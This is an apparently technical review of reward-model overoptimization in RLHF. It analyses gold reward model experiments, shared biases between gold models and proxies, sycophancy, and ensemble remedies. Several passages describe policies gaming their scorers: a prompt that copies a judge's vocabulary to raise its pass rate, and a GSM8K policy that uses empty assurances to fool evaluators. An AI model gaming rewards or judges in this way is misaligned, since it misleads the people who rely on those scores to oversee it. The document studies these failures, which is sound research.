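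Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Longer answers might always be better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. Past some length, longer answers stop improving, but the training data contains none that long. In other experiments with the same prompts, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

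The gold score falls only if extra length eventually does harm. Suppose the initial policy's response lengths are normally distributed, and a response x standard deviations longer than average has a proxy score of x and a gold score of x − 0.1x². Shifting the whole distribution upwards raises the average proxy score with the least KL divergence from the initial policy. A shift of s standard deviations gives a divergence of s²/2 nats.

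| Increase in average length | KL (nats) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 12 | −2.4 |

This proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the gold score on the initial policy's responses. It misorders a pair only when the two lengths add up to more than 10 standard deviations, which practically never happens, so no ordinary held-out test would reveal a problem. With d = √KL, the gold gain is d(1.41 − 0.2d), which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. A slight curvature that the proxy misses can therefore produce such a curve without any noise, though this example doesn't show that the real curves arose this way.

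### Telling extrapolation from heavy tails

The lowest point of the gold curve can help distinguish two kinds of error. Independent heavy-tailed noise returns the gold score to its starting level, because the selected responses are of average quality. Extrapolation error can push the score below that level, as in the last row of the table.

In a gold reward model experiment, every response has both a proxy score and a gold score, so researchers can also plot the difference between the two for a large sample from the initial policy. If the errors were heavy-tailed, the plot would show a few enormous ones among good and bad responses alike. Extrapolation error might hardly appear in this sample, and would grow as the policy moved away from the initial one.

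A third test is to train a second proxy on fresh comparisons from the initial policy and have it score the responses that the first one overrated. If the first proxy's errors were random, the second should give these responses ordinary scores. But if both proxies had learned from similar data that longer is better, the second would overrate long responses too.

The steepness of the fall is a less reliable guide. Heavier tails make the problem worse when the discrepancy is independent of the goal. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds a case where, among heavy-tailed discrepancies, those with somewhat lighter tails drive the expected value of the goal to zero faster.

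Selection can fail even when the errors average out at each level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed and the proxy is exact except for responses within one standard deviation of the average, where its errors are normal with a mean of zero. A very high proxy score is then far more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an excellent one. As the selection threshold rises, the average quality of the selected responses approaches a limit, which Kwa and colleagues give as 0 but which works out at 1. Selection fails here because the size of the errors depends on quality, even though the errors have no heavy tail and don't favour bad responses over good ones on average.

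Experiments that change the proxy's training data favour the extrapolation explanation. Ackermann and colleagues treat overoptimization as a distribution shift and correct for it with importance weighting. They periodically retrain the proxy on the same comparisons, giving more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to write. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chat without new labels. Wolf and colleagues ran repeated rounds of RLHF and found that labelling an optimised policy's responses helped even when the number of labels stayed the same, which also favours this explanation.

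The success of reweighting also suggests that extrapolation and capacity error are hard to separate. If a proxy could represent the gold model exactly and had enough labels covering all kinds of response, it would learn the right scores everywhere, and changing the weights would make no difference. A proxy that is too small can't score every response correctly, and ordinary training makes it most accurate on the responses that are common in its data. As the policy moves, the proxy's errors on rare responses start to matter. This fits with β shrinking smoothly as the proxy grows, which Gao and colleagues read as an improvement in robustness. A defender of the first claim could therefore call the fall in gold score a form of capacity error. But the proxy's size isn't the only cause, because the same network trained on the same labels did better once the labels were reweighted.

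*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports a related result that uses known answers instead of a gold model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n sampling rose and then fell as n increased. With a more pessimistic scoring rule, accuracy kept improving.

### Common and rare errors

Optimisation can also expose errors that were there from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an exact model of five possible responses and two flawed proxies.

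| Response | Initial probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates the two rarest responses. Proxy B scores those correctly but greatly overrates the most common one, which is worthless. Best-of-n sampling gives these average true rewards:

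| n | True reward with proxy A | True reward with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, the true reward rises and then falls, as in the earlier example with three responses. With proxy B, it falls from the first extra sample. Khalaf and colleagues list both shapes among four that are possible as optimisation increases. The other two are steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery.

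Limiting how far the policy can move protects against proxy A's errors better than against proxy B's. Wahi also tried a restricted method that can only tilt the distribution in one fixed direction, as a stand-in for changing the prompt. At the largest tilt allowed, it reached a true reward of 0.60 with proxy A but only 0.04 with proxy B. The direction of a policy's change can matter more than its size. In a separate example with three equally likely responses, the proxy overrates only one. A policy that moved 0.013 nats towards that response had an average proxy error of 0.40, while one that moved 0.280 nats away from it had an average error of 0.15.

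Researchers train the proxy on labelled pairs of responses from the initial policy, which makes errors like proxy B's unlikely in a gold reward model experiment. Response a would appear in 75% of such pairs and response e in about 1%, so 10,000 comparisons would include roughly 7,500 chances to correct the proxy's score for a and 100 to correct its score for e. A proxy with enough capacity should therefore learn the common responses first and make its worst mistakes on the rare ones, which helps explain why gold curves usually start by rising. This initial rise is weak evidence that light optimisation is safe outside these experiments, because real labels may be consistently wrong about a common kind of response.

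Finite-label error and extrapolation error also overlap in Wahi's example. If response e appears in only 100 of the proxy's training pairs, the proxy has too few labels for e, and e is also a kind of response that the training data barely covers. More labels would help, but collecting them from the initial policy would be inefficient, since 99% of the pairs wouldn't contain e.

### Relying on a correlate

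A proxy can also reward something that correlates with quality without causing it, which is causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues again use length as the example. If informative answers tend to be both better and longer, length predicts quality and the proxy may learn to reward it, even though making an answer longer doesn't make it better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a trained reward model that had inadvertently learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

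Gao and colleagues expected causal errors to look much like noise in their experiments. In the simplest case, the two are the same. Suppose the gold score is informativeness, and length is informativeness plus padding of equal variance. If the proxy scores length, padding acts as the noise, k is one half, and best-of-n sampling raises the gold score half as much as the proxy score. The gold score rises because best-of-n only chooses among samples from the initial policy, and the longer samples are more informative on average.

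Reinforcement learning can break the link between length and informativeness. If padding is easier to learn than informativeness, the policy could raise the proxy score while the gold score stays flat, or falls if the gold model penalizes padding. The curve could then look like the result of extrapolation error. Researchers could distinguish the two errors by adding filler to responses. If filler raises the proxy score of an ordinary-length answer but not its gold score, the proxy is relying on a correlate. If both scores rise at ordinary lengths and diverge only at extreme ones, the proxy is extrapolating badly. The test works only if the gold model doesn't reward filler.

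### Manipulating the proxy

Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy, because they judged their models too weak to do this. They thought more capable systems might do it one day, possibly with an abrupt change in behaviour that broke the measured trends, so they warned against extrapolating their formulas. By 2026, Wahi had described a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, without improving the precision of finding defects. Such copying doesn't require any reasoning about the judge, however.

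The 2022 judgement applied to small policies from the GPT-3 family, so it provides little evidence about whether a stronger policy in the same experiment would manipulate its proxy. If it did, the gold curve would show the damage only where the manipulation worked on the proxy but not on the gold model.

### What α and β measure

Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α, the linear coefficient of the gold score, as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart. Theory gives this interpretation some support. With normal scores and independent noise, the largest possible gold gain at a given KL is √2 × ρ × d, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and gold scores under the initial policy, so noise alone would give a straight line in d, with no β. In the example with variances of 1 and 0.5, ρ is 0.82 and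 the slope is 1.15, compared with 1.41 for a perfect proxy.

Recalibrating the proxy's scores removes much of the gap that is supposed to measure the noise. If the proxy is the gold score plus noise, the best multiplier is roughly k, so in the same example a proxy gain of 3 becomes about 2, the same as the gold gain. Any sizeable difference in slope that remains after recalibration probably has a cause other than noise.

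A further problem with the reinforcement learning formula, R = d(α − β log d), is that the unit of KL determines whether α varies with proxy size. At a KL of 1 nat, log d is zero and R equals α. Gao and colleagues found that a single α fitted every proxy size, which means that the fitted curves all passed through the same gold gain at 1 nat. Measuring KL in bits would have left the curves unchanged but moved part of β into α, so α would have varied with proxy size. The amount of noise in a proxy can't depend on the unit of KL. The best-of-n formula doesn't have this problem, because a change of units only rescales its α.

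A commenter in the forum discussion of the paper doubted more generally that Goodhart effects should be "so neatly" separable into terms. Gao, posting as leogao, maintained that some regressional Goodhart can be cleanly separated, namely when the proxy is the gold score plus noise that meets the proof's assumptions, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". The length examples support him, since a preference for long answers can act as noise, a misleading correlate or a bad extrapolation, depending on what made the training answers good and how far the policy moves.

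The first claim is therefore too narrow. Gold reward model experiments also capture errors that arise when optimisation leads the policy to produce unfamiliar responses, and those errors are the most likely cause of the fall in the gold curve.

| Kind of error | Present in gold reward model experiments? | Sign in the gold curve |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise with light tails | Yes | Rises more slowly than the uncalibrated proxy score, but never falls |
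| Independent noise with heavy tails | Possible, but the evidence is against it | Rises, then returns to its starting level |
| Capacity error on familiar responses | Yes, if the proxy is too small | Smaller gains, with a fall only if features the proxy ignores get worse |
| Extrapolation error | Yes | Rises, then falls, possibly below its starting level |
| Large errors on common responses | Unlikely, since the labels cover them well | Falls from the start |
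| Reliance on a correlate | Probably | Looks like noise, or flattens or falls if the policy produces the correlate without the quality |
| Manipulation of the proxy | Not expected with the 2022 models | Possibly a sudden break from the fitted curve |
| Error shared with the gold model | Not measured | None |

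## Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

A gold reward model experiment measures the difference between the gold model's scores and the proxy's, so it can't detect a mistake that both models make. The proxy may learn the mistake from the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, it labels them as preferred, and the proxy learns to overrate them too. The two models can also make the same mistake without the proxy learning it from the labels. If every labelled answer is under 500 words, the labels don't show how good a 3,000-word answer is, and two similar networks trained on similar text may well give it similar scores.

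When the labels are biased, the experiment still correctly measures how far the proxy falls short of the gold model, and omits only how far the gold model falls short of people. When the two models misjudge unfamiliar responses in the same way, the experiment also understates the proxy's own extrapolation error. For example, if both models overrate a 3,000-word answer that is mostly padding, the proxy's score is close to the gold model's but far above the score people would give.

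### A bias in the labels

Suppose quality q and length l are independent standard normal variables under the initial policy. People want quality and are indifferent to length, so the intended score is q. The gold model also rewards length, with a score of q + 0.5l. The proxy was trained on a limited number of gold labels, so its score is the gold score plus independent noise with variance 0.25.

The proxy score has a variance of 1.5, with 1 from quality, 0.25 from length and 0.25 from noise. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-1,000 raises the proxy score by an average of 3.24 × √1.5, or 3.97. Each component contributes to that gain in proportion to its variance, as gold score and noise did in regressional Goodhart. Quality contributes 2.65, and length and noise contribute 0.66 each. The gold score's gain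 includes the 0.66 from length.

| Labels | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Intent gain | Visible shortfall | Hidden shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3.97 | 3.31 | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Unlimited | 3.62 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0 | 0.72 |

With limited labels, the experiment measures only half of the shortfall. Unlimited labels remove the noise and make the proxy match the gold model exactly, so the experiment no longer measures any shortfall. The part it misses grows, because the selection that had gone to noise now goes to both quality and length. The extra labels benefit people by 0.25, but the gold score rises by 0.32.

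The gold score can also rank two proxies in the wrong order. Suppose a small proxy scores quality perfectly but can't detect length. Best-of-1,000 sampling with this proxy raises both intent and the gold score by 3.24. Sampling with an exact copy of the gold model raises the gold score by 3.62 but intent by only 2.90. An experimenter who relied on the gold score would therefore prefer the copy and attribute the small proxy's insensitivity to length to capacity error.

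So far the shared bias has only reduced the benefit of optimisation, but it can do more harm if people dislike excessive length. Suppose they prefer the typical length, so that intent is q − l², while the gold model still scores q + 0.5l and the proxy copies it exactly.

| n | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Intent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 1.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 0.97 |
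| 10,000 | 4.31 | 4.31 | 0.66 |

Intent peaks at an n of about 60 and then falls. The gold score keeps rising and never separates from the proxy score, so the experiment would show no overoptimization. Reinforcement learning could take the policy further. If it raised the gold score with the least possible KL divergence, then at 10 nats the gold score would have risen by 5 and intent would be back at its starting level.

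### Evidence that human labels contain such biases

Most gold models learned from human comparisons, so they can pick up the labellers' biases. Training a reward model on more of the same comparisons would not help. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) make this point formally in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They assume unlimited labels and a reward model that can represent any scoring function, which rules out errors from too few labels or limited model capacity. They then ask when the learned reward still favours sycophantic responses, meaning those that endorse a user's false belief.

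Whether the learned reward favours agreeing with a user's mistake depends only on comparisons between a response that agrees with the mistake and one that corrects it. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the reward is higher on average for agreeing responses exactly when the average log-odds of people choosing the agreeing response, taken over these pairs, is positive. The strength of people's preferences therefore matters, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose a policy has one way to agree and ten equally likely ways to correct the user. People choose agreement over nine of the corrections 55% of the time, but over the tenth, which is outstanding, only 1% of the time. The log-odds are 0.2 for each of the nine and −4.6 for the tenth, so the average is −0.28. The reward favours correction, even though people leaned towards agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

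Shapira and colleagues prove that if the average reward favours agreement, light optimisation makes the policy agree more often. Under heavier optimisation, a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse this effect.

They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made the policy more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

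If one of these models were the gold model, a proxy that learned its labels well would push the policy towards agreement on about a third of such prompts, and the gold score would rise. The test doesn't establish where the preference came from. Labellers may have rewarded agreement, or the reward models may have acquired the preference in pretraining or mis-scored responses that differed from their training data.

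*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists biases besides sycophancy that researchers have found in reward models, including sensitivity to small changes at the start of a prompt and to redundant whitespace or invented supporting details in a response. It also cites evidence that prompted language models favour long answers differently from how people do. A gold model can therefore have biases that its human labellers lacked, and it passes them on to the proxy through its labels.

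### Similar judgements of unfamiliar responses

Extrapolation error is the most likely cause of the fall in the gold curve, so it matters a lot whether the gold model extrapolates the way the proxy does. Take the earlier example in which a proxy scores a response x standard deviations longer than average at x, while its true score is x − 0.1x². The true score peaks at 12.5 nats and returns to its starting level at 50. Suppose the gold model has learned only half of people's dislike of excessive length and scores responses at x − 0.05x². The gold score then peaks at 50 nats, with a gain of 5. An experimenter who stopped there would have responses that people rate, on average, no better than those from before optimization.

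Suppose the proxy's and the gold model's errors are normally distributed, independent of quality, and equal in variance, with a correlation of ρ. If selection on the proxy score raises the proxy's average error by E, it raises the gold model's by ρE, so the measured gap is (1 − ρ)E instead of E. At a correlation of 0.7, the measured gap would be only 30% of the proxy's overestimate.

There is good evidence that pretraining shapes a reward model's judgements where labels don't settle them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models generally favoured words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based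 models favoured words about relationships. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found a similar pattern in two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom".

To rule out differences in training, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two base models with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the difference narrowed early in training and then stabilised about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a model built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both at that point.

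These experiments used one-word answers and measured how models differ from one another, so they don't show how far any model is from what people want. But they suggest that two reward models with the same base would share preferences that didn't come from the labels. Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family for both the gold model and all the proxies. Later researchers often took the two from different families, such as Pythia proxies with an AlpacaFarm gold model, which should make more of the proxy's error visible.

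Choosing a gold model from a different family than the proxy probably doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, but also for models that were individually more accurate. If the same is true of reward models, a better gold model could share more of its errors with a good proxy.

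### "True by definition"

Gao and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They call the mismatch between labels and intent an additional source of overoptimization that their setting doesn't capture, and they address the second problem in their warning about correlated reward models.

Researchers who use the design don't always name the same limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says the synthetic setup differs from reality and gives the example that model judgements are more consistent than human ones. Flipping some labels can imitate the missing variance, but it would not remove a bias that the gold model and the proxy share.

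Gao and colleagues define the ground truth as the gold model's output, so a defender of the design can reply that the gold score is correct by definition within the experiment. On this view, the experiment studies what happens when a policy optimises a learned copy of a fixed target, and the target's quality doesn't matter.

One fair answer to the complaint about biased labels is that a proxy may diverge from a gold model that overrates long answers in much the same way as it would from a better one. The shape of the gold curve could therefore be informative even if nobody would want the policy that the gold model scores highest.

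The reply that the gold model's output is the truth by definition is much weaker against the complaint that the gold model resembles the proxy. The definition makes the measurement consistent, but it doesn't make the gold model representative of human judgement, and researchers want the experiment to predict what happens when human judgement is the target. Where the labels give no guidance, a gold model with the proxy's architecture and pretraining is easier for the proxy to imitate than human judgement would be.

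### Reward models that differ only by a seed

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues measured how much shared pretraining matters. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in a random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text from a common corpus. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing a helpful dialogue, used human comparisons as training labels.

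The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At 3 billion parameters, for example, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Eisenstein and colleagues then used each model to pick the best of n responses and had the other models score its picks.

The table shows how much higher, on average, a model scored its own choice than the other models did. The last column is the first gap divided by the second.

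| Task | Size | Gap to models with the same pretraining seed | Gap to models with a different pretraining seed | Share detected with the same seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 220M | 0.08 | 0.28 | 27% |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 770M | 0.16 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 3B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 47% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 220M | 0.13 | 0.36 | 36% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 770M | 0.16 | 0.33 | 48% |
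| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 3B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 59% |

Judges that shared a pretraining seed with the ranker overrated its choices, compared with judges that didn't. A judge with the same seed would have missed between 41% and 73% of the overestimate that a judge with a different seed detected. All the judges were trained on the same human labels, so biased labels can't explain the difference. Judges with different seeds still have the same architecture, corpus and labels as the ranker, so even the overestimate they detect is probably smaller than the one measured against human judgement would be.

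Eisenstein and colleagues report that the effect persists in larger models. In dialogue, the difference between the two gaps shrank from 0.23 for the smallest models to 0.13 for the largest, but in summarisation it was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million.

During reinforcement learning on summaries, the researchers repeatedly sampled responses from the policy and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. The average correlation between the rankings fell as training went on, particularly with weak KL penalties, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds. So the choice of reward model to judge responses matters most for heavily optimised policies, which gold reward model experiments are designed to study.

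### The larger judge and PaLM-2

Eisenstein and colleagues first evaluated their policies with T5-XXL, a larger model fine-tuned on the same data as the smaller reward models. It was more accurate than any of them on held-out comparisons, at 79.5% on summaries. It resembled a gold model in this respect, although it hadn't produced their training labels.

The researchers worried that the gold model's errors might correlate with those of the smaller models because the models shared training data. They therefore added a second judge that hadn't seen the reward training data, Google's PaLM-2-Large, and prompted it to choose between the optimised policy's response and the initial policy's. They showed it each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority.

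The two judges mostly agreed about which methods were better. But the PaLM-2 evaluations showed more reward hacking under reinforcement learning, with win rates falling as the KL divergence grew. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate a policy's performance. In a gold reward model experiment, the judge and proxy are even more closely connected, because the judge produces the labels used to train the proxy.

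PaLM-2 isn't a human judge either, and it may have biases that T5-XXL lacks. The comparison shows that measured overoptimization depends on how closely the judge is related to the reward model, but it can't show how much overoptimization human judges would have found.

### Mistakes that an ensemble didn't prevent

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should keep a policy from exploiting any one model's mistakes. Averaging helped somewhat for best-of-64 summaries with 3-billion-parameter models. T5-XXL rated the chosen summary above the initial policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90.0% with the average of five with different pretraining seeds.

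Some errors persisted even across models with different pretraining seeds. Eisenstein and colleagues found five ways in which policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models differed drastically from both the initial policy and the training data.

| Task | Change in the optimised policy | What the training data contained |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | About half of responses became lists | About 8% lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike |
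| Summaries | Length doubled | Preferred responses slightly longer |
| Summaries | Longest passage copied from the post doubled | A slight preference for copying |
| Factual summaries | Summaries became shorter | No preference comparisons |
| Factual summaries | Fewer numbers | No preference comparisons |

The figures for dialogue and Reddit summaries come from policies trained on the ensemble. For the factual summaries, the reward models learned from judgements of whether one text follows from another, and a short, vague summary easily avoids contradicting the source.

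The changes to the Reddit summaries seem to come from a bias in the labels that optimisation amplified. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, the reward models learned this preference, and the policy then wrote summaries far longer than those in the data. Lists are harder to explain this way, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected responses. The reward models may instead have extrapolated in the same way from other features of good answers. Equal overall rates don't rule out a preference in the labels, though, since labellers might have liked lists for some prompts and disliked them for others.

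Eisenstein and colleagues say that all ensemble members shared these mistakes, which is slightly too strong for lists. The share of lists reached about 50% for policies trained on the ensemble and on each of three members, but not on the other two. A mistake can survive averaging even if only some members make it. If three members reward lists and the other two are roughly neutral, the average still rewards them.

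The researchers' explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases close to the training data but tend to underestimate it for cases far away. All the members can then extrapolate wrongly in the same direction, and their agreement looks like confidence. If one member were the gold model and another the proxy, a policy that answers everything with a list would count as a success in the experiment.

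### Splitting a human dataset

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues split one set of human comparisons into two non-overlapping parts and trained a reward model on each. They used one model for reinforcement learning and the other only to measure the result. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, both models' scores rose during training but diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point.

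The second model plays a similar role to a gold model, except that the first model didn't learn from its labels. Each model learned from its own sample of human choices, so chance errors due to limited samples differ between the two, and the gap between the models reveals these errors. The design also doesn't rely on human judgement resembling a larger network's.

Training the two models on separate halves of the preference data does not remove a bias common to the labellers. If people in both halves preferred agreeable answers, both models would learn to reward agreement, and the gap between their scores would be no wider. The models can also share errors from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues note that both base models were trained on the same data, and suggest that the gap may therefore understate reward hacking. Their own experiment supports this: a judge with the same pretraining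 seed as the ranker detected only about a quarter to three fifths of the overestimate.

A gap in the split-data design is therefore evidence of a real problem, but finding no gap would be weak evidence of safety.

### What disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why comparing models can't expose their common mistakes. They write each judge's score as true quality plus an error. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error in their average score has variance

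σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Averaging ten judges reduces the error variance from σ² to 0.1σ² if their errors are independent, but only to 0.55σ² if the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges could reduce it below 0.5σ².

Disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, is expected to be

σ² × (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

provided that no judge is consistently more generous than another on a given prompt. For the ten judges with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.45σ². The two quantities always add up to σ², because disagreement picks up exactly the part of the error that averaging removes. The part that remains, which a policy can exploit, leaves no trace in the disagreement.

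Scores alone can't reveal this remaining part. If we take any feature of responses that averages zero, such as half of l in the first example, and add it to the true quality of every response while subtracting it from every judge's error, the two changes cancel and every score stays the same. The scores would therefore be the same whether people value length and the judges are right to reward it, or people don't value length and all the judges reward it by mistake.

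The argument applies to a gold model and a proxy, which form a panel of two. Researchers can't distinguish the two worlds by adding proxies or seeds, or by improving the formula for the gold curve. They need a measure of quality from outside the panel.

Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in an outside measure looks exactly like an error common to all the judges. In the first example, the gold model and the proxy share an error with a variance of 0.25. If researchers compared both models with human ratings whose noise had a variance of 1, the shared error would appear to have a variance of 1.25. To correct this, they could collect two ratings per response, subtract one from the gold model's score and the other from the proxy's, and take the covariance of the differences. This gives 0.25 if the raters' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. If both raters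 favor long answers as the models do, the correction also hides that bias.

Afrin and Shihab found that the errors of real judges overlapped considerably, and estimated that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. They measured errors against another learned judge, so some of the overlap may come from noise in that judge. The choice of outside judge also mattered a great deal. Two learned judges from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where there is no answer key to check them against.

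### A shared error measured against known answers

Mathematics problems have answers that don't depend on any judge, so they can expose a mistake that a whole panel of judges shares. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K without using the correct answers in the reward. An evaluator model read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to over 90% when the policy acted as its own evaluator, close to the result of training on the correct answers.

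With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, with repeated final answers and empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think these phrases exploited the evaluator's general tendency toward "yes".

They then tried a panel of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was the average of the four log-probabilities, so a very low probability from even one evaluator greatly reduced a solution's reward. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed again as the panel's reward increased. The policy had found patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

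Models from different developers shared this error, so it didn't depend on a common pretraining seed or base model. Researchers who took the panel's score as the truth would have seen steady improvement throughout the collapse. The setup differs from a gold reward model experiment because the evaluators were prompted language models that hadn't learned from one another's labels, and one of them changed as the policy trained.

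A small amount of outside information made a large difference. Rentschler and Roberts repeated the training with the policy as its own evaluator, but included the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the problems. Accuracy remained stable with answers for 10% of the problems and declined slightly with answers for 1%.

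## Judging a remedy tested only against a gold model

Researchers often test remedies for overoptimization only against a gold model, and count a remedy as a success if the gold score climbs higher or stops falling. This shows that the remedy narrows the gap between the proxy and gold scores, or limits the harm the gap does. The same remedy may well help proxies trained on human labels, since they also have errors from finite labels, limited capacity and extrapolation. But the gold score cannot reveal errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. To predict how well a remedy will work with human labels, researchers therefore need to know which error it reduces and how much of the real problem comes from that error.

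### Ensembles against a gold model

Ensembles are a good test case, because researchers have tried them with both gold and human labels. Coste and colleagues fine-tuned five proxies from the same pretrained Pythia model on the same gold labels. Only the random seed differed. They then combined the five scores, R₁ to R₅, in three ways:

mean: average of the Rᵢ

worst case: smallest of the Rᵢ

variance-penalised: average of the Rᵢ − λ × variance of the Rᵢ

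Here λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The invented scores below show how the rules differ.

| Response | Five proxy scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bad answer that one proxy overrates | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 5.2 | 1.20 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

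Averaging the scores lets one badly wrong proxy rank a bad answer above the good one. The other two rules prevent this, but no rule helps when all five proxies make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues state that worst-case scoring prevents overoptimization as long as at least one proxy doesn't overestimate the true reward.

The experiments optimised a 1.4B policy using best-of-n sampling, up to n = 12,500 (about 8.4 nats), and 3,000 steps of PPO. Each was run with clean gold labels and again with 25% of the labels flipped. In the main best-of-n experiments, with 44M-parameter proxy reward models, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimisation with either clean or noisy labels. Averaging still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

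With PPO, the two conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but didn't remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 removed it and barely lowered the gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and the 0.01 penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best.

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. For best-of-n, Coste and colleagues report a gain in final gold score of about 30% with clean labels and 70% to 75% with flipped ones. But a percentage of a reward score is hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. They also report how often the gold model scored the ensemble's response above a single proxy's, which shows a useful but much less dramatic gain. With variance-penalised scoring, the ensemble won 57% of comparisons with clean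 labels and 58% with flipped ones under best-of-n, and 60% and 63% under PPO.

### Why the design suits ensembles

An ensemble of this kind can penalise only errors that depend on the seed, and the experiment contains many of these. With clean labels, the proxy with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise, while others with lower losses did. Disagreement between the five proxies nearly tripled during PPO against the average score, so the policy was moving towards responses that some of them overrated. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, disagreement rose by only about 20%.

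Flipping labels adds to this kind of error. All five proxies trained on the same flipped labels, yet they disagreed much more at the start than proxies trained on clean labels, probably because each fitted the wrong labels differently over five passes through the data. Coste and colleagues say they used noisy labels in some of their best-of-n tests because overoptimization was hard to observe otherwise. So they tested the remedy on a problem they had partly created with random errors, which it handles well.

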